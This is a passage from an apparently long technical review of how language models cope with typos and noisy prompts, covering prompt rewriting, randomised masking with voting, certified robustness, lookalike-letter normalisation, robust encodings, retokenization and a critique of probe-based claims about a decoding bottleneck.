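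Mu and colleagues also tested an ordinary spell-checker, which replaces each unknown word with the most common dictionary word within two edits and ignores the context. It beat the noisy baseline in five of six comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.9 points, but lowered accuracy on one set of simple equations from 89.2% to 86.4%. The full method did better in all six. The spell-checker's record is much better than that of the Hybrid variant of input prompt masking, which also used a spell-checker but masked the words it flagged. The comparison is loose because the models and problems differ, but it's another hint that masking a misspelled word does harm by discarding its remaining letters.

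### What separates the successes from the failures

A rewriter that changes the user's wording can also make a noisy prompt worse. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) studied the clean-up that dictation software applies to speech. Qwen2.5-7B turned written questions into conversational speech, with hesitations and false starts, and a language model then tidied the result. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions. On GSM8K, they scored 5.7 points lower with the spoken version than with the written questions, and 6.6 points lower after Qwen had tightened the spoken wording. Results were no better when Llama did the editing. Asking for a concise, textbook-style version increased the loss to 26.3 points.

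Compression did part of its damage by changing the question. Averaged over six benchmarks, it reduced accuracy by 24% relative to clean prompts, but by only 15% on questions that a language-model judge considered unchanged. The lighter clean-up may have failed for a different reason, because the model that produced the spoken version might have lost details that no editor could restore. Real speech might keep those details. Still, Hu and colleagues show that tidier text isn't necessarily easier to answer. They found that accuracy correlated strongly with how many of the original question's tokens survived (0.79) and only weakly with how many new ones appeared.

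Whether rewriting helps depends heavily on the kind of noise. If a word is misspelt, a good rewrite restores tokens that the typo destroyed. A rambling but correctly spelt request still has most of its original tokens, so every change risks losing one. Substituted words fall in between, because the original token is gone but the text offers few clues to what it was.

Two other conditions, the strength of the rewriter and the room for improvement, depend on each other. Suppose that a share $p$ of rewrites is correct. If a correct rewrite restores clean accuracy and a faulty one gives accuracy $A_{\text{faulty}}$, rewriting every prompt pays only if

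$$p > \frac{A_{\text{noisy}} - A_{\text{faulty}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{faulty}}}.$$

Zhuo and colleagues measured 94% accuracy on clean prompts and 28% after faulty rewrites. At those rates, if the model solves 43% of the noisy problems unaided, the rewriter has to be right about 23% of the time to break even. If the noise is mild and the model already solves 90%, the rewriter has to be right about 94% of the time. The real threshold for mild noise is probably lower, since errors in the rewrite would tend to be smaller too, but the rewriter still has to be more reliable when the model does well unaided. A rewriter that helps a model with severe noise can therefore easily hurt one that reads the noisy prompt well. GPT-4o's results in *GSM-Noise* fit this pattern. Noise lowered its accuracy by only about four points, and refining the prompt lowered it by nearly two more.

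It's less clear whether the model should keep the original prompt beside the rewrite. Keeping it offers some protection, and the gains in *GSM-Noise* and in the study of inserted characters came from prompts that kept it. But self-denoising replaced the noisy instruction entirely and still helped. Mu and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 to correct the errors and answer in a single prompt worked worse than leaving them in for four of six combinations of noise and problem set. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 a single prompt for both steps, and the model usually did better. The studies used different instructions and noise, and none tested the same rewrite with and without the original, though that would be an easy experiment.

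Rewriting will probably help less as models get better at reading noisy text on their own. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K problems with its thinking mode off and on. Thinking reduced the loss from neighbouring-key typos from 6.8 points to 1.8 without a separate rewriter, but the loss on compressed questions grew from 27.0 points to 33.5.

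## Can voting over masked copies or re-encoding the text remove the noise?

A rewriter makes a single repair, so one bad repair can spoil the answer. Randomised masking makes many copies of the prompt, masks a random share of the words in each, and takes a vote over the answers, so the result depends less on any one copy. Unlike input prompt masking, it doesn't need a detector to find the corrupt words, because random masking hides them in some of the copies.

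Voting over masked copies comes from work on protecting text classifiers against deliberate swaps of a few words. *RobustMask* (2025), a recent version for models that rank documents, argues that if many words are masked and only a few are corrupt, a copy rarely keeps every corrupt word, and those that remain are usually too few to mislead the model. This argument works best when someone chose the corrupt words to act together. A single typo can cause an error by itself, so for ordinary noise it's safer to go by how often a copy masks every corrupt word.

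### How often a copy hides the right words

Suppose a text contains two corrupt words, and the procedure masks each word independently with probability β. A copy hides both corrupt words with probability β², which is 64% if β is 0.8. But useful words are just as likely to be masked, and how much this matters depends on the task. A film review might contain six words that each give away the reviewer's opinion, so a copy that hides both corrupt words is usable if at least one of the six survives. The probability of this is β²(1 − β⁶). A maths problem might contain eight words and numbers that must all survive, which reduces the probability to β²(1 − β)⁸.

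| Share masked | Both corrupt words hidden | Review: a clue also visible | Maths: all needed words also visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 1 in 149 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 80% | 64% | 47% | 1 in 610,000 |
| 90% | 81% | 38% | 1 in 123 million |

For the maths problem, 20% is already the best rate. (With $d$ corrupt words and $k$ needed ones, the best rate is $d/(d+k)$.)

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because models can read many typos, so a copy with a visible typo may still lead to the right answer. Wrong answers to a maths problem may also be spread over many numbers, so the right answer could win with a small share of the vote. But masking also causes errors, because at a masking rate of 20%, 83% of the copies lack at least one needed word, whether or not the prompt contains typos.

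Voting also can't restore a corrupt word that the answer depends on. Every copy of "Whay is the capiral of France?" either keeps "capiral" or masks it, leaving "the … of France", so no copy contains "capital".

### From RanMASK to purification

Zeng and colleagues published RanMASK, an early method of this kind, in 2021. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's results on AG News, a collection of news articles that a classifier sorts by topic. The last column gives the median number of changed words that the method provably tolerates.

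| Share masked | Accuracy (%) | Changed words tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 |

The classifier named the right topic for 91% of the articles even with nine in ten words hidden. Like the film review above, a news article usually contains many clues to its topic.

Later methods fill in the masks before classifying the text. *MaskPure* does this, and at a masking rate of 60% it tolerates two changed words with 94.0% accuracy. RanMASK tolerates the same number at that rate with 95.7% accuracy, so these figures show no advantage from refilling. The paper presents *MaskPure* as more efficient because it reaches its best guarantee at 60% masking, whereas RanMASK reaches its best at 90%. It also acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair.

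Refilling makes more sense for general-purpose language models, which often haven't trained on heavily masked text. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) calls the results of plain randomised masking on such models "far from satisfactory". Its method, SelfDenoise, has the language model repair each masked copy before classifying it. Tests with Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on two datasets showed better results than earlier methods. (Despite the name, this isn't the self-denoising that Agrawal and colleagues tested, which rewrites the user's text without masking anything.)

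In a follow-up, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), the model fills in the masked words if the masking rate is low. If the rate is high, it deletes the masks instead, because guessing that many words could change the sentence's meaning.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) mask each token with a set probability, such as 10%, fill the gaps with a diffusion language model, and pass the result to a second model for classification. This method closely resembles input prompt masking, except that it picks the tokens at random.

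The refilled text doesn't always match what the user wrote. In one of the paper's examples, a request to "hack into" a corporate network came back as a request to "log into" one. That change is welcome in a safety system, but it's an error if the goal is to repair the prompt.

Chen and colleagues also tried ordinary language models as refillers. Vicuna often repeated its instructions, and Llama 3 sometimes returned "(no output)". GPT-4o followed the instructions much better and gave stronger guarantees than the diffusion model. It lost this advantage when the procedure replaced tokens with random ones instead of masks. GPT-4o then had to work out which tokens were wrong, and it changed too many words. Random tokens aren't typos, but this is further evidence that finding the errors is a large part of the difficulty.

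### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee, or certificate, rests on a short argument. Let $p$ be the share of masked copies that receive a certain verdict, and suppose that someone changes $d$ tokens of the original text. A copy hides all $d$ positions with probability $\beta^d$, and such copies look exactly the same before and after the change. Nothing is certain about the other copies, so the worst case is that all of them lose the verdict. The share after the change, $p'$, therefore satisfies

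$$p' \ge p - (1 - \beta^d).$$

With β = 0.1, this is a weak promise. Even if every copy of the original text receives the right verdict, the guaranteed share after one changed token is 10%, and after two it's 1%. A majority needs much heavier masking. With β = 0.9 and $p$ = 0.95, the share stays above one half for up to five changed tokens, which matches RanMASK's median at that rate. (RanMASK masks a fixed share of the words, so its own bound is slightly different.)

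Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by not requiring a majority. They certify detectors that label requests as harmful or harmless, and each detector flags a request if more than about 46 in a million copies look harmful. They chose this threshold after testing 100,000 copies of each prompt in a harmless set and finding none flagged. On 50 harmful requests, the four detectors could tolerate an average of 1.00 to 2.00 changed tokens. When they recalculated the results for three of the detectors with a threshold of 10% or 50%, the average fell to zero.

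Heavier masking doesn't fix this kind of detector. For Llama 3 8B, raising the masking rate from 10% to 50% lowered the average from 1.82 tokens to 0.94, because the masks hid more of the words that made the request recognisable.

The guarantee also covers only replaced tokens, not inserted or deleted ones, which are a very common kind of noise. It doesn't apply, for example, when a typo splits a word into more tokens. Methods that count words, such as RanMASK, can treat "capiral" as one replaced word, but a dropped word or a missing space still changes the word count.

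Even where the guarantee applies, it ensures only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A system that provably tolerated one changed token in the question about France would have to give the same answer for Greece. Chen and colleagues state the general limit that if removing $K$ tokens is enough to destroy a text's meaning, no sensible guarantee can cover more than $K - 1$ changes. They estimated this limit at 2.12 tokens on average for their harmful requests. The limit is zero for the question about France, or for a maths problem in which every number matters.

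The computing demands are also very high. Chen and colleagues drew a million masked copies of each prompt, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics processors. With 10,000 copies per prompt, the average for three detectors would have been 1.39 tokens instead of 1.64. A service that needs only a vote, without a proof, can use far fewer copies.

### Why long answers are harder to vote on

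A detector writes one word per copy, so its votes are easy to count. A solution to a maths problem can run to hundreds of tokens, and a vote over 100 copies requires writing 100 solutions. Two solutions rarely match word for word, so the vote has to use only the final number. The vote can select an answer, but it doesn't combine the reasoning from different solutions.

Chen and colleagues point out that their mathematics can cover such answers if a judge marks each output as right or wrong. The certificate would then apply to the share of right outputs. They add that certification may still be difficult in practice, and their experiments cover only detectors. The formula above shows one reason for the difficulty. A detector can work with a threshold of 46 in a million because harmless prompts almost never trigger it, but nobody would accept a maths answer that only one copy in 20,000 supports.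 Another reason is that, outside a benchmark, no judge knows the right answer.

Refilling can also distort the vote. If the diffusion model replaces the 22 in "22 guests" with the same wrong number in many copies, those copies will lead to the same wrong answer, which may win.

### Lookalike letters: when an exact repair is possible

Re-encoding needs only one copy of the prompt, and for some kinds of noise it can undo the damage completely.

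Unicode, the standard list of characters that computers use, includes a normalisation procedure called NFKC that turns decorative characters into plain ones. It's predictable and takes little compute, but it can change the meaning of a prompt. In a maths problem, for example, it would turn "5²" into "52" and "2½ hours" into "21⁄2 hours".

NFKC doesn't change a Cyrillic "а" in "capital", because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin one. Fixing it takes a table of lookalikes, such as the one the Unicode Consortium publishes. A program can use the table to replace Cyrillic letters with their Latin doubles, but it should do so only in words that also contain Latin letters, since the Russian word "сор" (litter) looks just like the English "cop". A one-letter word such as "a" has no other letters to check, but the language of the surrounding words usually shows which alphabet the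 letter belongs to.

This repair can be exact because each substituted letter still identifies the letter it replaced. When a letter is missing, the program has to guess it.

Yadav and colleagues call lookalikes the most damaging character noise for diffusion models but not for autoregressive ones, although their own scores rank them as the mildest for LLaDA. The scores for LLaMA-3 put them last too (higher means more damage):

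| Noise | LLaDA, GSM8K | LLaMA-3, GSM8K | LLaDA, TriviaQA | LLaMA-3, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.580 | 0.749 | 0.551 | 0.635 |
| Transposition | 0.525 | 0.701 | 0.641 | 0.645 |
| Insertion | 0.348 | 0.551 | 0.470 | 0.584 |
| Neighbouring key | 0.266 | 0.537 | 0.454 | 0.647 |
| Lookalike letter | 0.129 | 0.389 | 0.441 | 0.573 |

On GSM8K, lookalikes hurt LLaMA-3, the autoregressive model, three times as much as LLaDA.

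The paper's explanations also conflict. According to the appendix, LLaDA may suffer because its tokenizer turns lookalikes into rare tokens. In the main text, the explanation is that autoregressive models benefit from tokenizers that convert lookalikes to Latin letters. But LLaDA uses LLaMA-3's tokenizer, which can't do both. The measurements are a better guide than the explanations here, at least for LLaDA. The table doesn't include Dream.

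If the scores are average values of RDI, as seems likely, lookalike characters lower LLaDA's GSM8K score of 62.5 by about 8 points. A lookup table that restored every letter would recover all of those points, because the model would receive the clean prompt. Yadav and colleagues' broad conclusion that robustness can't be patched on is therefore too strong for this kind of noise. But deleted letters would lower the score by about 36 points under the same assumption, and no lookup table can restore those letters.

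### Giving a word and its typos the same code

Typos can't be reversed letter by letter, but an encoding can try to make them irrelevant. In *Robust Encodings* (2020), Jones and colleagues put a fixed function α in front of a classifier $g$, so that the system's output for a text $x$ is

$$f(x) = g(\alpha(x)).$$

The encoding function maps words and their typos to shared codes, and the classifier trains on the codes. If "capital", "capiral" and "captial" all have code 417, the classifier receives the same input for all three, so these typos can't change its prediction. The same encoding can work for many tasks and with any type of classifier.

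A guarantee also takes much less computation with shared codes than with random masking. If one letter in each word can be replaced, a sentence of ten five-letter words has about 10²¹ possible versions, far too many to test. But if eight of the words always keep their code and the other two can each take one of two codes, there are only four encoded versions. Running the classifier on all four gives the exact worst case. The guarantee covers only typos, so the system doesn't have to ignore the difference between France and Greece.

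The cost is that merging typos can merge distinct words. Suppose that an encoding works word by word and has to keep a word's code the same whenever one letter is replaced by another. The string "nive" is one letter away from "nine" and also one letter away from "five". The requirement therefore forces

$$\alpha(\text{nine}) = \alpha(\text{nive}) = \alpha(\text{five}),$$

and "Tom has nine apples" becomes identical to "Tom has five apples". A classifier that judges film reviews would hardly notice. A model that solves maths problems could no longer do its job, even on prompts without a single typo.

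A looser encoding could keep "five" and "nine" apart and assign "nive" to one of them, say "five". Every "nine" mistyped as "nive" would then be encoded as "five". The encoding could instead give "nive" its own code, but then the typo would change the classifier's input again. Every option gives up either some protection against typos or some distinctions between words.

Encoding is also hard to apply to existing chatbots. Jones and colleagues train their classifier on encoded text, but an existing language model was not trained on the codes. A program could translate each code back into the most common word that shares it, but it would then be a spelling corrector that ignores context. With the strict encoding above, it would change every "nine" to "five" or every "five" to "nine".

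### Splitting the text differently

An existing model can accept one alternative encoding, single characters, because they are already in its vocabulary. A program can feed it "capital" as seven tokens instead of one. The typo "capiral" then differs from "capital" in one token out of seven, whereas the usual split might leave the two words with no tokens in common.

To find out what this costs, Zhuo and colleagues gave nine models the clean GSM8K problems one character at a time:

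| Model | Normal tokens | Single characters | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 91.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6 | 91.5 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 86.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 69.6 | 13.2 |

The large models read text in this form almost as well as usual, while the smallest lost more than half of its correct answers. The models didn't comment on the odd input or write out the words before solving the problem, so they presumably reassemble words internally. This is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that Llama2-7B usually recovers a correctly spelt word from its fragments.

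Zhuo and colleagues found one kind of noise for which splitting text into single characters helps. When they inserted the letter "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than with two inserted letters. The tokenizer had been merging the extra letters with their neighbours into misleading tokens, and splitting the text into characters removed the anomaly. They didn't test whether this also helps with ordinary typos.

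To help with typos, splitting the text into single characters would have to recover more points than it loses, which looks unlikely for smaller models. Hu and colleagues measured a loss of 6.8 points from neighbouring-key typos for Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. Splitting the text lowered the same model's score by 6.4 points on clean problems. The test conditions differ, but even recovering all the points lost to typos would barely offset that loss. Qwen3-32B has more room for a net gain, though a model that size probably loses less to typos. Splitting also makes the prompt several times as long.

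The same text can be split in many other ways between whole words and single characters. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, studied the effect of picking one of these splits at random, for example "prob" and "able" instead of "probable". Every byte of the text stays the same, which separates the effect of the split from the effect of wrong letters. They call a model symmetric if it treats all splits alike.

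Models only partly learn this symmetry. Jain and colleagues compared the internal vectors that OLMo-2-7B, a model with public training checkpoints, computed for the usual split and for random ones. Over the course of training, the difference shrank in the early and middle layers but didn't disappear, and it grew in the final layer. The average shift for prompts with typos showed the same pattern. The final layer in this analysis only rescales the output of the layer before it, so part of the growth may come from the rescaling.

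The remaining differences can be useful. Jain and colleagues had the model answer each problem under several random splits and counted it as solved if at least one answer was right. The share of solved problems rose with the number of splits in both maths and programming. Some programming tasks could be solved only with random splits, not by drawing several answers from the usual split, but random splits could also hurt performance on easy problems.

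For programming tasks, a user can often run tests to find the one program that works, but a user with a trivia or maths question usually can't check the answers and would have to take a vote. If two splits out of ten lead to the right answer, Jain and colleagues' measure counts the problem as solved, but the right answer could easily lose the vote. Voting over splits would avoid the main weakness of voting over masked copies, since every copy keeps all the words, but it would also keep all the typos, because "capiral" is still misspelt however it is split.

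## Why do prompt fixes fail, and does the fault lie in decoding?

Yadav and colleagues explain the failure of input prompt masking (IPM) with an argument in five steps:

1. A simple classifier can tell from a model's internal states which tokens are corrupted. It is right more than 93% of the time in all four models.
2. The models still answer noisy prompts worse than clean ones.
3. So the models register the corruption but fail to discount it while they write the answer. This is the *decoding-stage bottleneck*.
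4. If the fault lies there, editing the prompt shouldn't help.
5. IPM edited the prompt and didn't help.

The paper's abstract states this argument more confidently than its body does. In the body, the evidence is "consistent with" a bottleneck, the probe is "correlational", and causal tests are left to future work. According to the abstract, the models "perfectly encode" corruption, which isolates the problem "entirely to a decoder routing failure".

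Even the cautious version has a gap between steps 3 and 4, because a perfect correction would remove the noise that the model supposedly mishandles. The earlier steps have problems too, starting with what the classifier measured.

### What the probe measured

The classifier is a *linear probe*. It takes the vector $h$ that a model has computed for a token at some layer and estimates the probability that the token is corrupted:

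$$P(\text{corrupted} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model alone. A probe this simple can't do much work of its own, so high accuracy suggests that the information is easy to read from the vector.

Yadav and colleagues used 100 prompts per condition and took vectors from 17 layers, numbered 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 30, plus 31. They trained a probe on 80% of the data, tested it on the rest, and reported the accuracy (%) at the best layer:

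| Model | GSM8K, swapped letters | GSM8K, deleted words | TriviaQA, lookalikes | TriviaQA, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 94.7 | 96.3 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| LLaMA-3 | 93.8 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| Dream | 95.8 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 95.3 | 95.4 |

The layer numbers can't be right for every model because they assume 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, as *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) notes. Picking the best of 17 layers on the test data also makes the probe look slightly better than it is.

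The results for deleted words are harder to explain. In "What is the of France?" every remaining token is correct, so there is no corrupted token to label, yet three of the four models score highest on deletions. A score of 96.3% doesn't fit a probe that classified whole prompts, because 100 clean and 100 noisy prompts would leave 40 for testing, and accuracy would move in steps of 2.5 points. The code may instead have compared each token with the one at the same position in the clean prompt. Every token after the first deletion would then count as corrupted, and the probe could do well just by learning that corrupted tokens come late in the prompt.

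It's also unclear what accuracy a useless probe would get. Yadav and colleagues describe "a balanced 80/20 train/test split", which could mean equal numbers of clean and corrupted tokens, or the same proportions of each in the training and test sets. If 85% of the tokens were clean, a probe that always answered "clean" would be right 85% of the time. The paper also reports AUROC, which ranges from 0.92 to 0.99. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random corrupted token a higher score than a random clean one, and it doesn't depend on the proportions. With equal numbers of clean and corrupted tokens, an AUROC of 0.92 would usually go with an accuracy of about 84%. That is well below every accuracy in the table, so at least one test set may have contained mostly clean tokens.

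### Odd tokens and real errors

A probe can detect many typos without understanding the sentence. If the tokenizer splits "capiral" into "cap" and "iral", a list of fragments that are rare in correct English would catch "iral". A Cyrillic letter in an English question is even easier to detect. The clean tokens may also be easy to recognise, because every GSM8K prompt starts with the same instruction. If the noise in the probing test covered the whole prompt, as in the main experiments, the same undamaged instruction words appeared repeatedly among the clean tokens.

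The score at the embedding layer would help to settle this, because each token's vector there comes straight from the vocabulary and doesn't yet depend on the neighbouring words. If a probe reached 90% there, most of the result would come from recognising unusual tokens. The signal peaked early in Dream, which would fit that explanation, but in the middle-to-late layers in LLaDA, which suggests that context added something. It's impossible to tell how much without the scores.

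Hewitt and Liang proposed a more general check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and train a second probe to predict these labels. The labels mean nothing, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

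$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

If a probe finds corrupted tokens with 95% accuracy but also learns random labels with 90% accuracy, the 95% is weak evidence about what the model represents. As a thorough control, *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on shuffled labels for every task, architecture and layer, with ten shuffles and three model seeds, and their accuracy never rose above the baseline. Such controls are limited because their accuracy depends on the vectors as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. According to *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the probe reads a randomly initialised model.

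For typos, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* uses a more specific control, pairing each misspelt prompt with a correctly spelt one that has the same number of tokens. Where "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", the control splits "young" into "y" and "oung". A probe trained on typos should not flag "y" and "oung". If it does, it has learned to detect unusual splits. Real-word errors such as "weak" for "week" would test the opposite case, an error without an unusual split, because only the context shows that the word is wrong.

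### Detecting an error and knowing the correction

Even if the probe passes all these tests, it would show only that the model's states mark "capiral" as a possible typo, not that they identify the intended word as "capital". In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with Llama2-7B, the last fragment of a misspelt word came to resemble the intended word in only about 40% of cases. A model could therefore detect nearly every typo but fail to identify the intended word for more than half of them. The decoding-stage account is supposed to rule out this kind of reading failure.

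In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained one probe to predict whether a prompt is corrupted and another to predict whether the model will fail on it. They tested five language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on prompts that contained irrelevant sentences or had words deleted, replaced or scrambled. The failure probe used only the model's state after the first block of layers. Given a prompt the model would get wrong and one it would get right, the probe rated the first as riskier 78% of the time. The tenth of prompts that it rated riskiest included about 26% of the failures.

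Some information about failure is available long before the model writes anything. The probe might only be recognising hard questions, so its result doesn't show that the early layers cause the failure. But its 78% is a better guide to whether the model will fail than the 93% from a probe that only detects corruption, since a model can answer many corrupted prompts correctly.

A detector with 94% accuracy also flags correct words, and these can outnumber the corrupted words it flags when a prompt has few errors. In a 60-word prompt with 9 corrupted words, a probe that is right 94% of the time on both corrupted and correct words flags an average of 8.5 corrupted words and 3.1 correct ones. If the prompt contains only one typo, the probe flags it 94% of the time, but also flags an average of 3.5 correct words.

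### Divergence and attention

Yadav and colleagues compared how the diffusion models generate from clean and noisy prompts. They recorded the predicted tokens at eight points during generation and counted how often the two runs disagreed. For LLaDA on GSM8K, the runs disagreed 28% of the time, and confidence dropped.

The 28% divergence is hard to interpret without a comparison, because two clean versions of a problem with slightly different wording would also lead to different intermediate predictions, and LLaDA can phrase a correct solution in many ways. The paper doesn't report the divergence separately for the problems that LLaDA still solved. If it were 25% on those and 30% on the rest, we could learn very little from the overall figure about why the model fails.

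Studies of autoregressive models show that divergence and failure are only loosely connected. Qin and colleagues broke a model's output score down into *interactions*, the joint effects of groups of words. For example, "green" and "hand" together can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. When they changed only the template around a question, 60 to 80% of the important interactions changed sign or changed in strength by at least a factor of two, even when the answer stayed the same.

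Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured divergence directly. At each layer $\ell$, they averaged the model's vectors over the prompt and computed

$$D(\ell) = 1 - \cos\left(\bar{h}^{\text{clean}}_\ell,\ \bar{h}^{\text{noisy}}_\ell\right),$$

which is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction. With inserted letters, swapped letters and keyboard errors, the final divergence was roughly four to five times as large in Llama-3-8B as in Phi-3.5, a smaller model from Microsoft. Yet Llama-3 still solved 87 to 90% of the problems it had solved without noise, and Phi-3.5 only 60 to 72%. The model whose states moved further kept more of its accuracy.

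The attention analysis has a different gap, which is that it covers only the autoregressive models. Attention determines how much a model draws on each earlier token, and Yadav and colleagues measured how much of it goes to corrupted tokens. They define this as a fraction of all attention, but treat values above 1 as a sign that attention is concentrated on the noise. A fraction of the total can't exceed 1, so they presumably divided it by the share of tokens that are corrupted. The autoregressive models gave less attention to lookalike letters and shifted their attention after word deletions. Yadav and colleagues conclude that diffusion models lack this kind of compensation, but they couldn't read those models' attention weights to check.

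The accuracy figures don't support the conclusion either. LLaMA-3 lost a larger share of its accuracy than LLaDA on all three tasks, even though LLaMA-3 supposedly compensates for noise and LLaDA doesn't. If the shifts in attention protect a model, something else in LLaDA more than makes up for their absence.

It's also hard to distinguish processing the prompt from decoding in these models, because none of the four has a separate encoder that processes the prompt and passes the result to a decoder. The distinction is especially hard to make in LLaDA, which processes the prompt and the unfinished answer together at each of its 128 steps.

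### Why the bottleneck doesn't rule out prompt fixes

If the bottleneck is real, LLaDA can't discount a typo even when its states mark the typo clearly. Replacing "capiral" with "capital" would still help, because it leaves no typo to discount. On the GSM8K problems used to test IPM, LLaDA scored 49.5% with typos and 62.5% without, so a perfect corrector would recover all 13 points whether or not LLaDA registers the typos.

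The failure of a poor corrector doesn't help us choose between the two accounts either. Yadav and colleagues attribute IPM's losses to over-masking and false flags. These corrector errors would hurt even a model with perfect decoding, so the bottleneck isn't needed to explain why IPM failed.

If anything, the probe results should have made prompt editing look more promising. If a linear probe really finds corrupted tokens with 94% accuracy, it can already serve as a detector, probably a far better one than the probabilities that IPM used. Yadav and colleagues didn't try this. Rewriting a noisy prompt also raised accuracy in some cases, which is further evidence that step 4 doesn't hold in general.

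### When masking does more harm than good

A fix can repair most typos and still make a prompt worse, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. In the earlier 60-word prompt with 9 corrupted words, a masking method detects 90% of the corrupted words, and the model refills 70% of all masked words correctly.

The method masks 8.1 corrupted words and repairs 5.7 of them. It misses 0.9 and refills 2.4 incorrectly, which leaves 3.3 wrong words instead of 9. But it also masks a share $f$ of the 51 valid words and gets 30% of those wrong, so the number of wrong words after the edit is

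$$3.33 + 0.3 \times 51f = 3.33 + 15.3f.$$

This exceeds 9 when $f$ is greater than about 0.37, so the method does more harm than good once it masks more than about 37% of the valid words, or 19 of them.

With $c$ corrupted words, $v$ valid ones, a detection rate $d$ and a share $q$ of correct refills, the break-even point is

$$f^* = \frac{c\,d\,q}{v\,(1-q)}.$$

The table gives the largest share of valid words that the method can mask before it does harm, for a detection rate of 90%:

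| Refills that are correct | 9 corrupted words in 60 | 1 corrupted word in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 37% | 3.6% |
| 90% | No limit | 14% |

If a prompt has a single typo and the refill rate is 70%, three valid words are already too many to mask. Ordinary users' prompts are much closer to this case than to one with nine corrupted words in 60.

The 37% limit is also too high for the heavily damaged prompt. The method has hidden 27 of that prompt's 60 words, so the model has to guess each one with nearly half of the context missing and would probably get fewer than 70% right. The calculation treats a wrong refill as no more harmful than a typo. A model can often read "capiral", but a refill of "population" leaves no trace of the original word. If a wrong refill does twice as much harm as a typo, the limit drops from 37% to 11%.

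If the probe were used as the detector and were right 94% of the time on both kinds of words, masking with it would reduce the 9 wrong words to 4. With only one typo in 60 words, though, masking would leave 1.4 wrong words on average, which is worse than leaving the prompt alone. Even a good detector should therefore not be used on a nearly clean prompt.

### Why an edit adds no information about the intended prompt

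Information theory sets a general limit on what any prompt fix can achieve. Let $X$ be the prompt that the user meant, $N$ the noisy version they typed, and $E$ the edited version. The *mutual information* $I(X;N)$ measures how much seeing $N$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If the editor sees only $N$, then

$$I(X;E) \le I(X;N).$$

This is the *data-processing inequality*. It holds because the editor produced $E$ from $N$ alone, so a reader who has $N$ learns nothing more about $X$ from $E$. The two texts together are therefore only as informative about $X$ as $N$ is, and $E$ alone can't be more informative than both together.

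Editing a prompt could never help an ideal reader who knew everything about how people phrase questions and make typos. Language models aren't ideal readers, so an edit can help them in two situations.

In one case, the editor has information that the answering model lacks. A stronger model can correct prompts for a weaker one, and a rewriter can train on thousands of pairs of damaged and clean texts. The editor might also receive input besides the prompt, such as the scanned page behind a badly recognised sentence. The inequality doesn't apply then, because $N$ is no longer the editor's only source.

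In the other case, the answering model uses its input poorly. Zhuo and colleagues give a clear example, in which Qwen3-30B both rewrote the problems and answered them. It solved far more of the problems with inserted characters when told to remove the noise first. The instruction described the kind of noise to expect but gave no information about the individual problems. The noisy text must therefore have contained enough information to solve the extra problems, but the model didn't use it until it wrote out the question. This resembles the bottleneck that Yadav and colleagues describe, but here the weakness is why rewriting helps.

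In IPM, LLaDA both repairs the prompt and answers it, so the repair adds no knowledge that the answering step lacks, except in the variants that consult a dictionary. Masking a corrupted word also discards its correct letters, so the refilling step has less information than the answering step would have had from the unmasked prompt.

Any edit that commits to one reading discards the others. In "What is the capital of Austrlia?", the misspelled word is one letter away from both "Australia" and "Austria". Suppose 80% of people who type this mean Australia. A corrector that always chooses "Australia" is right as often as it can be, but one user in five gets Canberra instead of Vienna. A model that receives the original spelling can give both capitals or ask which country the user means. If the next message is about skiing near Salzburg, the model can infer that the user meant Austria. It can't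 do any of this after the corrector has replaced the word, unless the system keeps the original text beside the correction.

### Repair inside the model

The answering model does some denoising of its own, which is one reason an outside edit helps less than one might expect. Zhuo and colleagues found signs of this in how Qwen3-30B restates a noisy question. It writes "the" as a single token, even though the prompt has a separate token for each letter, with noise in between. When the researchers gave it an example also split into single letters, it still wrote whole words. If it were skipping the noise and copying letters one at a time, it would be more likely to write them that way too, so it seems to recognise the words before it starts to write.

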